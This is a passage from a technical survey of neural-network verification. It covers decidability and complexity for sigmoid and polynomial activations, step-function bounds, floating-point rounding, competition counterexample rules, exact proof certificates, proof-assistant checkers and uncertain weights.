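The remaining obstacle is that a verification question only asks whether some input exists, whereas Tarski's statements can alternate between "for all" and "there is". Isac and colleagues get around this with a theorem by Macintyre and Wilkie, which lets them work with the function e^(1/(1 + x²)) instead. A known method removes the alternations from formulas containing this function.

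The converse depends on NLReLU, and Isac and colleagues leave a version without it to future work. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) likewise states the equivalence only for "a particular set of activation functions". An algorithm for Tarski's problem would be enough to verify networks with only sigmoid and tanh units, but no one has proved that such an algorithm is necessary or that verifying these networks is undecidable.

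### One hidden layer is easier

The substitution u = e^(x₁) turned the curved region above into a polynomial inequality, which Tarski's algorithm can handle. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018) use this idea in *Verisig* to prove that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer and rational weights. Fractional weights only require a finer substitution. If one unit takes x/2 and another takes x/3, then w = e^(x/6) turns their exponentials into w³ and w².

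Their theorem also requires the input region to be a box and the exponential of every hidden unit's constant to be rational. Each end point of the box, divided by a common denominator of the weights, must also have a rational exponential. These conditions exclude most networks that an engineer would write down, although Ivanov and colleagues call such assumptions mild. The exponential of a non-zero rational number is never rational, so a constant of 0.5 or a box that ends at 1 violates the conditions.

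An extra step avoids this restriction when the constants and end points are rational. Every exponential of them is then a power of a single number t = e^(1/D), for some whole number D. Tarski's methods can determine which values of t make the polynomial formula true. These values form finitely many intervals, and each end point is a root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients. Since e^(1/D) is not a root of any such polynomial, calculating enough of its digits shows whether it lies in one of the intervals.

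The substitution stops working at the second hidden layer. Computing a unit there may require the exponential of s(x₁), which is e^(u/(1 + u)), so an exponential remains whatever variable one chooses. For deeper networks, Ivanov and colleagues prove decidability only by assuming Schanuel's conjecture, an unproven conjecture in number theory. It is roughly that numbers and their exponentials satisfy no polynomial equations beyond the expected ones. Macintyre and Wilkie showed that if the conjecture is true, the answer to Tarski's question is yes.

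### Allowing a small error

Verification becomes decidable for any number of layers if slightly inexact answers are allowed. Ivanov and colleagues note this in a remark, based on earlier work on "delta-decidability". Given a small rational number δ, the procedure reports either that no input violates the property or that some input violates it once every constraint is loosened by δ. The first answer is a proof, but the second may be a false alarm. The result requires activation functions, such as the sigmoid, that a computer can calculate to any desired precision.

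In the example on the unit square, the largest sum is about 0.038 below the limit of 1.5, so a small enough δ gives a proof. If the largest sum equaled the limit, a property requiring the sum to stay below 1.5 would be violated. A property allowing equality would hold, but the procedure might report a possible violation for every δ.

Verisig uses differential equations rather than Tarski's methods. Because the sigmoid's slope is s(z)(1 − s(z)), a differential equation can generate the unit's output. This turns the network into a system that evolves over time, which can be joined to the equations of the car or aircraft that the network controls. Ivanov and colleagues verified one controller that drives an underpowered car up a hill and another that steers a quadrotor around obstacles. They also compared Verisig with a method that replaces the sigmoids with straight pieces and uses mixed-integer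 programming. That method was faster on small or shallow networks, but its running time grew exponentially with depth, while Verisig's grew linearly.

### Polynomial units and the existential theory of the reals

Some activation functions use no exponentials but still produce curved regions. The simplest is z². Tarski's theorem covers networks with this activation, so verifying them is decidable, but probably harder than verifying threshold or ReLU networks.

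The existential theory of the reals is the problem of deciding whether a combination of polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients has a real solution. The complexity class ∃ℝ contains every problem that translates into this one in polynomial time. It includes all of NP, and most researchers expect it to be larger. A problem is ∃ℝ-hard if every problem in the class translates into it in this way, and ∃ℝ-complete if it also belongs to the class.

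Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, lists a convenient ∃ℝ-complete problem. Its variables lie between 1/2 and 2, every constraint has the form a + b = c or ab = 1, and the question is whether all the constraints can hold together. One hidden layer of squaring units can express it. The input region enforces the sums, since they are linear. For each product, the network computes

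(a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab,

and the specification asks whether all these outputs can equal 2. Verifying networks of squaring units is therefore ∃ℝ-hard. It also belongs to ∃ℝ, because each unit adds only one polynomial equation, so it is ∃ℝ-complete.

The short proofs that put ReLU verification in NP are not available for smooth activations. If a squaring unit receives inputs between 1 and 2 and must not output exactly 2, the only violating input is √2, which has no finite decimal expansion. Rational values can also be too long to write down. Ten squaring units in a row turn the input 2 into 2¹⁰²⁴, which has 309 digits, and each further unit roughly doubles the number of digits.

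Networks with non-polynomial units can also be hard to verify. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow, 2024) reports a result from Wurm's 2023 paper on reachability that verification is ∃ℝ-hard for many common non-linear activation functions. Isac and colleagues mention similar results showing that verifying networks with arctangent or Gaussian units is at least as hard as deciding formulas of ordinary real arithmetic. These are lower bounds, so they do not imply that an algorithm for polynomials can verify all such networks.

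These problems go beyond linear arithmetic because they involve multiplying two unknown quantities, which can happen without a curved activation function. Wurm considers networks whose units pass their totals on unchanged, which are easy to verify when the weights are fixed. If the weights can vary, for example because of faults in the hardware that stores them, the unknown weights multiply unknown values from earlier layers. The problem is then ∃ℝ-complete, even if each weight can vary only within a very small range.

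### With a margin, the problem returns to NP

Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, study a version of the problem that ignores close calls. Given a margin δ, the verifier must

- answer "yes" if some input gives an output within δ of the forbidden set,
- answer "no" if every output is more than 2δ away from it.

If the closest output is between δ and 2δ away, either answer is acceptable.

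For the two sigmoids on the unit square, the forbidden outputs start at 1.5 and the closest possible output is about 0.038 away. With δ = 0.01, the verifier must return "no", which proves the property. With δ = 0.03 it may return either answer, and with δ = 0.04 it must return "yes" even though the property holds.

A "yes" answer now has a short proof again, namely a rational input. To check it, one calculates the network's output with an error of at most δ/4. The calculated output is within 1.25δ of the forbidden set if the true output is within δ of it, and more than 1.75δ away if the true output is more than 2δ away. One can therefore tell the two cases apart by checking whether the calculated distance is at most 1.5δ, without having to recognise an exact tie.

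A margin makes the problem decidable, but it is still NP-complete. Bournez and colleagues prove NP-completeness for sigmoid, tanh and most other common smooth units, even if no hidden layer has more than six units. Their hard examples need only four inputs. A polynomial number of linear programs can verify a threshold network with four inputs, whatever its depth, but depth alone can make smooth networks hard to verify.

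### Enclosing a smooth unit between two staircases

Threshold methods can still give reliable bounds for smooth networks. Li and colleagues enclose each activation function between two step functions. They divide the range of a unit's total input into short intervals and use the function's smallest value on each interval for the lower step function and its largest for the upper. Because the sigmoid is increasing, these are its values at the left and right ends of the interval.

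For a sigmoid whose total lies between 0 and 2, four intervals give the following steps, with the lower values rounded down and the upper values rounded up:

| Total z | Lower step | Upper step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.5000 | 0.6225 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.6224 | 0.7311 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 0.7310 | 0.8176 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 0.8175 | 0.8808 |

If z is 1.2, for instance, the table shows that the output lies between 0.7310 and 0.8176. The true value is about 0.769.

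The upper staircase is itself a sum of threshold units. It equals

0.6225 + 0.1086·b₁ + 0.0865·b₂ + 0.0632·b₃,

where the three bits are 1 when z is at least 0.5, 1 and 1.5, respectively. For a network with one hidden layer, an upper limit on the output thus becomes a bounded-output property of a threshold network, which linear programs can check. If the staircase network stays below the limit, so does the sigmoid network.

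Suppose again that s(x₁) + s(x₂) must stay below 1.5, but now on the triangle where both inputs are at least 0 and x₁ + x₂ is at most 2. The true maximum is about 1.462, at the point (1, 1). The staircases give these upper bounds:

| Steps per unit | Step width | Upper bound on the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.76 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.64 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 1.55 |
| 16 | 0.125 | 1.51 |
| 32 | 0.0625 | 1.49 |

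The last row, with 32 steps, proves the property because no point of the triangle has x₁ and x₂ in intervals whose upper values add up to 1.5 or more. For example, if both intervals start at 1.0625, adding x₁ − 1.0625 ≥ 0, x₂ − 1.0625 ≥ 0 and 2 − x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 gives −0.125 ≥ 0, which is false. The proof is again a set of infeasibility certificates, even though the region has a curved boundary.

Narrow steps create many more regions, because a unit with 32 steps contributes 31 parallel hyperplanes instead of one. With two inputs, 20 threshold units divide the plane into at most 211 regions, whereas 20 sigmoid units with 32 steps each can divide it into 183,211. Li and colleagues' logarithmic encoding reduces the number of binary variables but not the number of regions.

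In deeper networks, the method keeps a lower and an upper bound for every unit. To find the highest possible total of a unit in the next layer, it uses the upper bounds of inputs with positive weights and the lower bounds of those with negative weights. Some smooth functions, such as GELU, fall before they rise. Li and colleagues write these as the difference of two nondecreasing functions, which doubles the number of activations in the layer.

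### What narrower steps guarantee

Li and colleagues prove that the error of the optimised bounds is at most C × Δ, where Δ is the width of the widest step and C depends on the network. The guarantee covers classification margins, meaning the smallest lead of the correct class over a competing one. If this margin is not zero, using sufficiently narrow steps makes it possible to prove either that the correct class leads for every input in the region or that it falls behind for some input. The theorem assumes a closed and bounded input region and activation functions without jumps or infinitely steep points. The same reasoning applies to a limit on an output.

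In the triangle example, the constant C is easy to find. The sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4, so each unit's error is at most Δ/4 and the error of the sum is at most Δ/2. The maximum is about 0.038 below the limit, so any step width below 0.075 is certain to be small enough. In a deep network, C can be very large, because each further sigmoid layer can multiply an error by 10 if the absolute weights of every unit add up to 40.

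Li and colleagues tested the method on a sigmoid classifier for MNIST digits with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and ten outputs. They used 100 images with pixel values from 0 to 1 and let every pixel change by up to a set limit, which they varied from 0.02 to 0.18. As the limit rose, the share of images for which the network was truly robust fell from 94% to 1%, so the test included many close cases. As the number of steps per unit rose from 2 to 64, the share of conclusive answers approached 100% at every limit. The experiment supports the theorem for a small network but does not show how many steps a deep network would need.

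Steps are also not the tightest way to enclose a smooth function. For positive totals, the sigmoid lies below each of its tangents. The tangent at z = 1 gives

s(z) ≤ s(1) + 0.197(z − 1), approximately.

Adding this inequality for both inputs shows that the sum is at most 2s(1) on the triangle, where x₁ + x₂ − 2 is never positive. A single line per unit gives the exact maximum, while 32 steps only come close to it. General verifiers use linear bounds of this kind for sigmoid and tanh units. Staircases are useful mainly because they turn a smooth network into a problem suited to threshold methods or to the Ising hardware that Li and colleagues have in mind.

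Narrowing the steps may never prove a property that holds with no margin. Suppose both inputs lie between −2 and 2 and x₁ + x₂ is at most 0. Then s(x₁) + s(x₂) is at most 1, and it equals 1 everywhere on the line x₁ + x₂ = 0. An upper staircase lies above the sigmoid everywhere inside its steps, so the bound on the sum exceeds 1 however narrow they are. With narrow enough steps, the method can prove any limit above 1, such as 1.001, but not 1 itself. The earlier substitution u = e^(x₁), v = e^(x₂) proves the limit of 1 in one line, since x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 means uv ≤ 1.

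## Rounding, boundaries and proofs that can be checked independently

A proof that assumes exact real arithmetic may not hold for the program that runs the network, because computers store most real numbers approximately and round the results of most operations. A small error in the sum a unit computes changes a ReLU unit's output by at most the same amount, but it can change a threshold unit's output from 1 to 0.

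A unit that outputs 1 when 0.3 − x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise, should output 1 for the input (0.1, 0.2), because the total is exactly zero. But computers store numbers as binary fractions, and none of these three decimals has a finite binary expansion. In the common 64-bit format, the stored 0.3 is slightly too small and the stored 0.1 and 0.2 are slightly too large, so the computed total is about −2.8 × 10⁻¹⁷ and the unit outputs 0. In the 32-bit format, the stored 0.3 is too large by more than the other two errors combined, so the unit outputs 1.

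Suppose the specification requires this unit to fire whenever x₁ is between 0 and 0.1 and x₂ is between 0 and 0.2. The property can be proved on paper, because x₁ + x₂ is at most 0.3, but the 64-bit program violates it at the corner where x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 0.2.

The tie at (1, 1) in the running example is less fragile. The property was that the network always outputs 1 on the unit square, and unit 3's total, 2 − x₁ − x₂, is zero at that corner. Computers store small whole numbers exactly, so the program also gets zero. Elsewhere in the square, x₁ + x₂ is at most 2, and rounding to the nearest stored number cannot push the sum past 2. The property therefore holds for the program too, but if training had produced a constant of 1.9999999 instead of 2, the network would output 0 at the corner.

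Using whole numbers can also prevent rounding errors in the other unit. If the program measures both inputs in tenths, the unit computes 3 − 1 − 2, which is exactly zero. Digital sensors often deliver whole numbers already. If the inputs and first-layer weights are all whole numbers, 64-bit floating-point arithmetic makes no rounding errors as long as all intermediate results stay below 2⁵³.

For other networks, a verifier can remove the storage errors by using the stored values, which are exact fractions, instead of the decimals. Each operation still rounds its result, and the effect depends on the order of the operations. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, because the stored numbers near 100 million are 8 apart. Adding the two large numbers first gives 1. A unit that sums three such inputs and fires at 1/2 or more could therefore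 fire or not, depending on the order of addition.

### Allowing both outputs near a boundary

A verifier can account for these errors without knowing the order of the operations. Let z be a unit's true total, and suppose the program's total is always within d of it. If the program's bit is 1, its total is at least zero, so z is at least −d. If the bit is 0, z is below d. The verifier can therefore replace the exact rule with a looser one:

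- the bit may be 1 wherever z ≥ −d,
- the bit may be 0 wherever z ≤ d.

Either output is possible in the strip where z lies between −d and d. The program's bit pattern is always one that these rules allow. If linear programs show that no allowed pattern violates the property in X, the program satisfies it.

A suitable d is easy to calculate. When a program adds m products and a constant b, each term goes through at most m + 1 roundings. Each rounding changes a number by at most a fraction u of its size, where u is 2⁻⁵³ in the 64-bit format and 2⁻²⁴ in the 32-bit format. Apart from results too small for the format, the error is therefore at most slightly more than

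(m + 1) × u × (|b| + |w₁x₁| + … + |wₘxₘ|).

If the program also rounds the weights and inputs when storing them, m + 3 replaces m + 1 in the bound. For 784 pixels between 0 and 1, exactly stored weights between −1 and 1 and a constant of zero, the bound is about 7 × 10⁻¹¹ in 64-bit arithmetic and about 0.04 in 32-bit arithmetic. Actual errors are usually much smaller, but a proof has to cover the worst case.

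If the later weights are small whole numbers or halves, as in the example, only the first layer needs this treatment, because computers add such numbers exactly. Otherwise, the later units need their own margins.

On the rectangle [2.2, 2.8] × [0, 1], the example network never outputs 1, and the looser rules are still enough to prove it. The output unit fires only if b₄ is 1 or the other three bits are all 1. For b₃ to be 1, x₁ + x₂ must be at most 2 + d, but it is at least 2.2 in the rectangle. For b₄ to be 1, x₁ must be at least 3 − d, but it is at most 2.8. Neither bit can be 1 if d is below 0.2, and in 64-bit arithmetic d is around 10⁻¹⁵.

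The looser rules make the verifier incomplete. On the unit square, they allow b₃ = 0 at (1, 1) for every positive d, so the verifier reports a possible violation even though the program has none. Running the program at (1, 1) rules out that point as a counterexample but does not prove the property, so the answer is "unknown". An engineer could accept a slightly smaller region, with both inputs between 0.001 and 0.999, where the proof works for any d below 0.001.

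The looser rules can also allow many more patterns. Twenty lines through a single point divide the plane into 40 regions, but every total is zero at that point, so all 2²⁰ patterns become possible and the bound on the number of cells no longer applies. Geometrically impossible patterns may also appear. For instance, a unit for t ≥ 20 and a unit for t ≤ 20 can't both output 0 in exact arithmetic, but the looser rules allow it near t = 20. A list of rules that treats this pattern as a "don't care" is therefore no longer safe.

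### Verifying the program itself

A verifier can avoid the margin by reasoning about the program's arithmetic bit by bit. In theory this is harder than verifying a real-valued ReLU network. Wurm cites a proof by Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer that verification in fixed-width arithmetic is PSPACE-complete when the specification is about bits. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. It contains NP, and most researchers expect it to be larger.

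The available tools also struggle in practice. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of eight general software verifiers on neural network code written in C. These verifiers already look for bugs in industrial programs and take rounding into account. The benchmark has 912 examples, from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. The team established the correct answer to each, for example by building the property into the example or by testing every input.

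On average, the verifiers gave the correct answer in 11% of the examples, a wrong answer in 3%, and no verdict in the rest, so roughly one verdict in five was wrong. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. One suspected cause was the mathematical library, since C leaves the exact behaviour of functions such as tanh to each implementation. Supplying explicit code for these functions improved the results only slightly. Threshold units do not need such functions, but avoiding them would not by itself solve the problem of network size.

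Rounding can break a property that holds in exact arithmetic. For example, the SoftSign activation, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x grows. But in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 and about 0.93749994 at the slightly larger input 15.00000286. Adding 1 takes the larger input past 16, where the stored numbers are twice as far apart. The denominator rounds up, so it grows by a larger proportion than the numerator, and the quotient falls.

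Manino and colleagues also report, citing earlier work, that such discrepancies are large enough to invalidate many proofs by neural network verifiers. Engineers usually pass networks to these verifiers in the exchange format ONNX, which doesn't record enough about the implementation to prevent this. For instance, it doesn't specify which algorithm computes a convolution, and different algorithms round differently.

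### How the 2026 competition checks counterexamples

The organisers of VNN-COMP faced the same difficulty in deciding which counterexamples to accept. In earlier years, they allowed a counterexample to violate the constraints by up to a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changes the problem being checked. Suppose the property is that the example network never outputs 1 when x₁ lies between 2.2 and 2.9999 and x₂ between 0 and 1. The property holds, but with a tolerance of 0.001 a tool could submit x₁ = 3, where the network does output 1. The organisers would then have to accept both a proof and a counterexample for the same property.

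In 2026, the input of a counterexample had to meet the original constraints exactly. The organisers then ran the network on it in a fixed software environment and compared the result with the output constraints. They distinguished two kinds of accepted counterexample:

| Input constraints | Output constraints | Points | Refutes another tool's proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| met exactly | met exactly | full | yes |
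| met exactly | met to within 10⁻⁴ | full | no |

A tolerance for outputs was kept because a genuine counterexample close to a boundary can give a slightly different result in the reference software than in the tool that found it. The tolerance would rarely help with a network that ends in a threshold unit, because a wrong output from that unit is off by 1.

Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is a compromise. The reference software also rounds, so its output may differ from the real-valued network's, and another version might classify a borderline case differently. Fixing the version makes the decision reproducible, but the decision still depends on the implementation.

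The rule also leaves proofs unchecked. If a tool reports that a property holds, the report counts as correct unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. Yet the verifiers make rounding errors of their own. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, computes its bounds in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic. Tsao and Talbot's *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* describes a significant gap between the soundness of such methods in theory and in implementation. One competitor, ACT, checks its computed bounds against the results of running the network on sample inputs, which can reveal an error but cannot rule one out.

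### Checking a proof in exact arithmetic

A solver can search in floating-point arithmetic and still produce a reliable proof if a separate program checks the result in exact arithmetic. The multipliers from Farkas' lemma suit this well because checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, gives a checker for inequalities of the form Av ≤ b, where v is the list of variables. It receives one multiplier per inequality, with all numbers written as fractions, and works as follows:

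1. It rejects the certificate if any multiplier is negative.
2. It multiplies the left-hand sides, adds them up, and rejects the certificate if any variable remains.
3. It does the same with the right-hand sides and rejects the certificate if the sum is zero or more.
4. Otherwise it accepts.

A preparatory step can turn every inequality into one with whole numbers by clearing the denominators and dividing by any common factor. For the triangle of the example network and the rectangle that starts at x₁ = 2.2, this gives:

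| Inequality | In whole numbers | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2 | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2 | 5 |
| −x₂ ≤ 0 | −x₂ ≤ 0 | 5 |
| −x₁ ≤ −11/5 | −5x₁ ≤ −11 | 1 |

The left-hand sides cancel and the right-hand sides add up to −1, so the checker accepts.

The checker could also accept a sum of exactly zero, provided that at least one strict inequality has a positive multiplier. This would cover proofs that end in a contradiction such as 0 > 0.

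Multipliers from a floating-point solver rarely cancel exactly. Suppose the solver returns 1, 1 and 0.9999999 for the original three inequalities. The sum leaves 0.0000001x₁ on the left, so the checker rejects the proof. But X limits x₁, so a program can cancel the remainder by adding 0.0000001 times the bound −x₁ ≤ −11/5. The same correction works for any bounded box, as long as the right-hand side stays negative after the corrections.

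Checking a certificate takes little computation. A contradiction in d variables needs at most d + 1 inequalities, each with d coefficients and a constant, so checking one certificate takes at most (d + 1)² multiplications. That is nine for a threshold network with two inputs and 121 for one with ten. The tree search for 50 first-layer units and two inputs uses at most 20,875 linear programs, so checking all its certificates takes fewer than 190,000 multiplications. But the numerators and denominators can become long, which slows down each step.

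ReLU certificates can be larger than those for threshold networks, because Gokavarapu's version keeps every unit's total and output as a variable. An ACAS Xu network with five inputs, 300 hidden units and five outputs therefore has 610 variables, and each certificate has up to 611 multipliers. In a threshold network, only the inputs are variables, since a checker can run the later layers on bits.

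A complete proof usually combines several certificates in a tree. In the companion paper on incremental verification, Gokavarapu attaches each certificate to the on-off choices on which it depends. For the example network and the rectangle, three branches are enough to prove that the output is never 1:

- If b₄ = 1, then x₁ ≥ 3, which contradicts x₁ ≤ 2.8.
- If b₄ = 0 and b₃ = 1, the certificate in the table gives a contradiction.
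- If b₄ = 0 and b₃ = 0, the output unit's total is at most 2 − 5/2, so it does not fire.

The checker must also confirm that the branches cover every case. It must derive the inequalities from the network itself, because if they were built from a misread weight, a valid certificate would prove something about a different network.

The same tree can cover the rounding errors of the running program. If we replace the exact inequalities with the looser ones with margin d, the multipliers still give a contradiction for any d below 0.2.

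A second kind of certificate proves a bound. If the multiplied inequalities add up to c·v ≤ τ, or to something stronger, then c·v can never exceed τ. A checker can use these certificates to confirm a solver's intermediate bounds as well as its final answer. Gokavarapu proves that both kinds of certificate are sound and supports the approach with worked examples and an outline for experiments, but doesn't report measurements on large networks.

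Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, already produced a proof tree with Farkas certificates for a separate checker, but that checker was an ordinary program that could contain errors.

### Checkers with proofs of their own

A proof assistant can close this gap. It is a program in which people write mathematical proofs in full detail, and a small trusted core checks every step. The work described here mostly uses Rocq, formerly called Coq.

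In *Formalizing Piecewise Affine Activation Functions of Neural Networks in Coq*, Aleksandrov and Völlinger (2023) defined networks with piecewise affine activation functions in the Coq proof assistant. They also wrote a procedure that composes the functions of a network's layers into a single piecewise affine function, and proved the procedure correct. Coq's built-in methods for linear arithmetic can then prove properties of that function. Aleksandrov and Völlinger used ReLU as their test case and suggested using Coq when automatic verifiers fail.

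Aleksandrov and others followed this in 2026 with Rocq-NN-Roll, a formally verified neural network prover. According to *Formally Certifying the Vertex Set of a Polyhedron Faster than Informal Enumeration* (Allamigeon, Id-Sahra and Strub, 2026), it reduces verification to testing whether systems of linear inequalities have solutions. It does this by eliminating the variables one at a time, a method formally proved correct, instead of checking certificates from an outside solver.

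Elimination doesn't require the user to trust an outside solver, but it can be slow. In the worst case, 20 inequalities become 100 after the first variable is eliminated, 2,500 after the second and more than 1.5 million after the third. Allamigeon and colleagues give no running times in their description of the tool. A certificate checker avoids this growth, because an unverified solver can find the multipliers by any method.

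Allamigeon and colleagues apply the certificate approach to finding all corners of a polytope. Verifiers that test a function only at a region's corners need a complete list, since a missing corner could invalidate the proof. It is easy to check that a listed point is a corner, but harder to check that the list is complete.

For each corner in the list, the method finds the directions in which that corner is the farthest point of the polytope. The list is complete exactly when these sets of directions together cover all directions. In the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), the three sets cover every direction in the plane. If (0, 2) were missing from the list, no set would include the upward direction.

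So that the covering can be checked, the certificate divides the sets into simple cones, which may overlap. The checker tests a condition on how the cones fit together, which needs no arithmetic with coordinates, and counts the cones that contain one chosen direction. If the condition holds and the count is odd, the cones cover everything. Almost all the remaining numerical work is confirming that the listed points lie in the polytope.

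The tests used standard families of polytopes, such as cubes, and did not include regions of neural networks. The checker, compiled to machine code, was typically between 1.5 and more than five times as fast as lrslib, a widely used C program that finds the corners by reverse search. A user needs to both find the corners and check them, so the check typically adds between a fifth and two-thirds to the time for finding them, not counting the time to prepare the certificate.

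The checker was slower when run inside Rocq itself, but it still confirmed two well-known polytopes, one with 20 dimensions in 30 seconds and one with 23 dimensions in 70 seconds. An earlier method had taken more than an hour. That task also included certifying which corners share an edge.

The formal proof is not yet complete. The rule about odd numbers and the correctness of the edge check have been proved only on paper, because Rocq's libraries lack the necessary topology. The program that generates the certificates needs no proof, because a mistake in it could cause the checker to reject a certificate but not to accept a false result. Allamigeon and colleagues wrote this program with the help of generative AI tools.

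### When the weights are uncertain

Rounding errors have known limits, but some faults change the weights themselves. Radiation or an attacker can flip bits in memory, and analog chips store every weight only approximately. Verification must then determine whether some choice of weights, each within a given interval, and some input together violate the specification. Wurm proved in September 2026 that this problem is ∃ℝ-complete even for networks with identity activations, which a single linear program can verify when the weights are fixed.

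The proof encodes equations in the weights. The network's only input is fixed at 1, so a unit that receives it through a weight a outputs a. To express ab = 1, Wurm uses one stored weight q in two places, where it multiplies 1 and a, so one unit outputs q and another outputs qa. The problem is then whether the outputs can satisfy both q = b and qa = 1, as the specification requires. Sums such as a = b + b go directly into the specification because they are linear.

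Even the equations a = b + b and ab = 1 have no rational solution with positive weights, because they require 2b² = 1, which makes b equal to 1/√2, or about 0.707. A solver for linear inequalities with rational coefficients cannot exactly represent a fault with such irrational weights.

The problem stays ∃ℝ-complete even if better hardware shrinks the intervals in proportion to any fixed power of 1/P, where P is the number of weights. Wurm concludes that the weights cannot simply be added as variables to a mixed-integer program, because the constraints would multiply unknowns. No other encoding of polynomial size can work either, unless ∃ℝ equals NP. For ReLU networks, proving that no fault within the intervals causes a violation is just as hard, in the corresponding class for "for all" statements, ∀ℝ.

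The proof depends on using a stored weight twice, as convolutional layers do. Wurm leaves open how hard the problem is if each weight appears only once and varies independently, or if only one weight is faulty.

Threshold networks can avoid the difficulty in some of these cases. Suppose every weight varies independently, the inputs are never negative, and the later layers have enough slack that small faults never change their outputs. The largest possible total of a first-layer unit is then a linear function of the inputs, with every weight and the constant at the upper end of its interval. The smallest is also linear, with each at the lower end. The unit's output bit can be 1 exactly where the largest total is at least zero, and 0 exactly where the smallest total is negative, so linear programs can again decide the question exactly.

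For example, suppose every weight and constant in the example network can be off by up to 1%. Unit 3 can then fire only if 2.02 − 0.99x₁ − 0.99x₂ ≥ 0, so x₁ + x₂ must be at most about 2.04. Unit 4 can fire only if x₁ is at least about 2.94. Neither unit can fire in the rectangle [2.2, 2.8] × [0, 1], and with both off, the output unit's total is at most 2.02 − 2.475 = −0.455. The network therefore never outputs 1 there, however the weights and constants vary within 1%. If two units shared a stored weight, the same calculation would still give a valid proof, but it might report violations that require the weight to have two different values at once.
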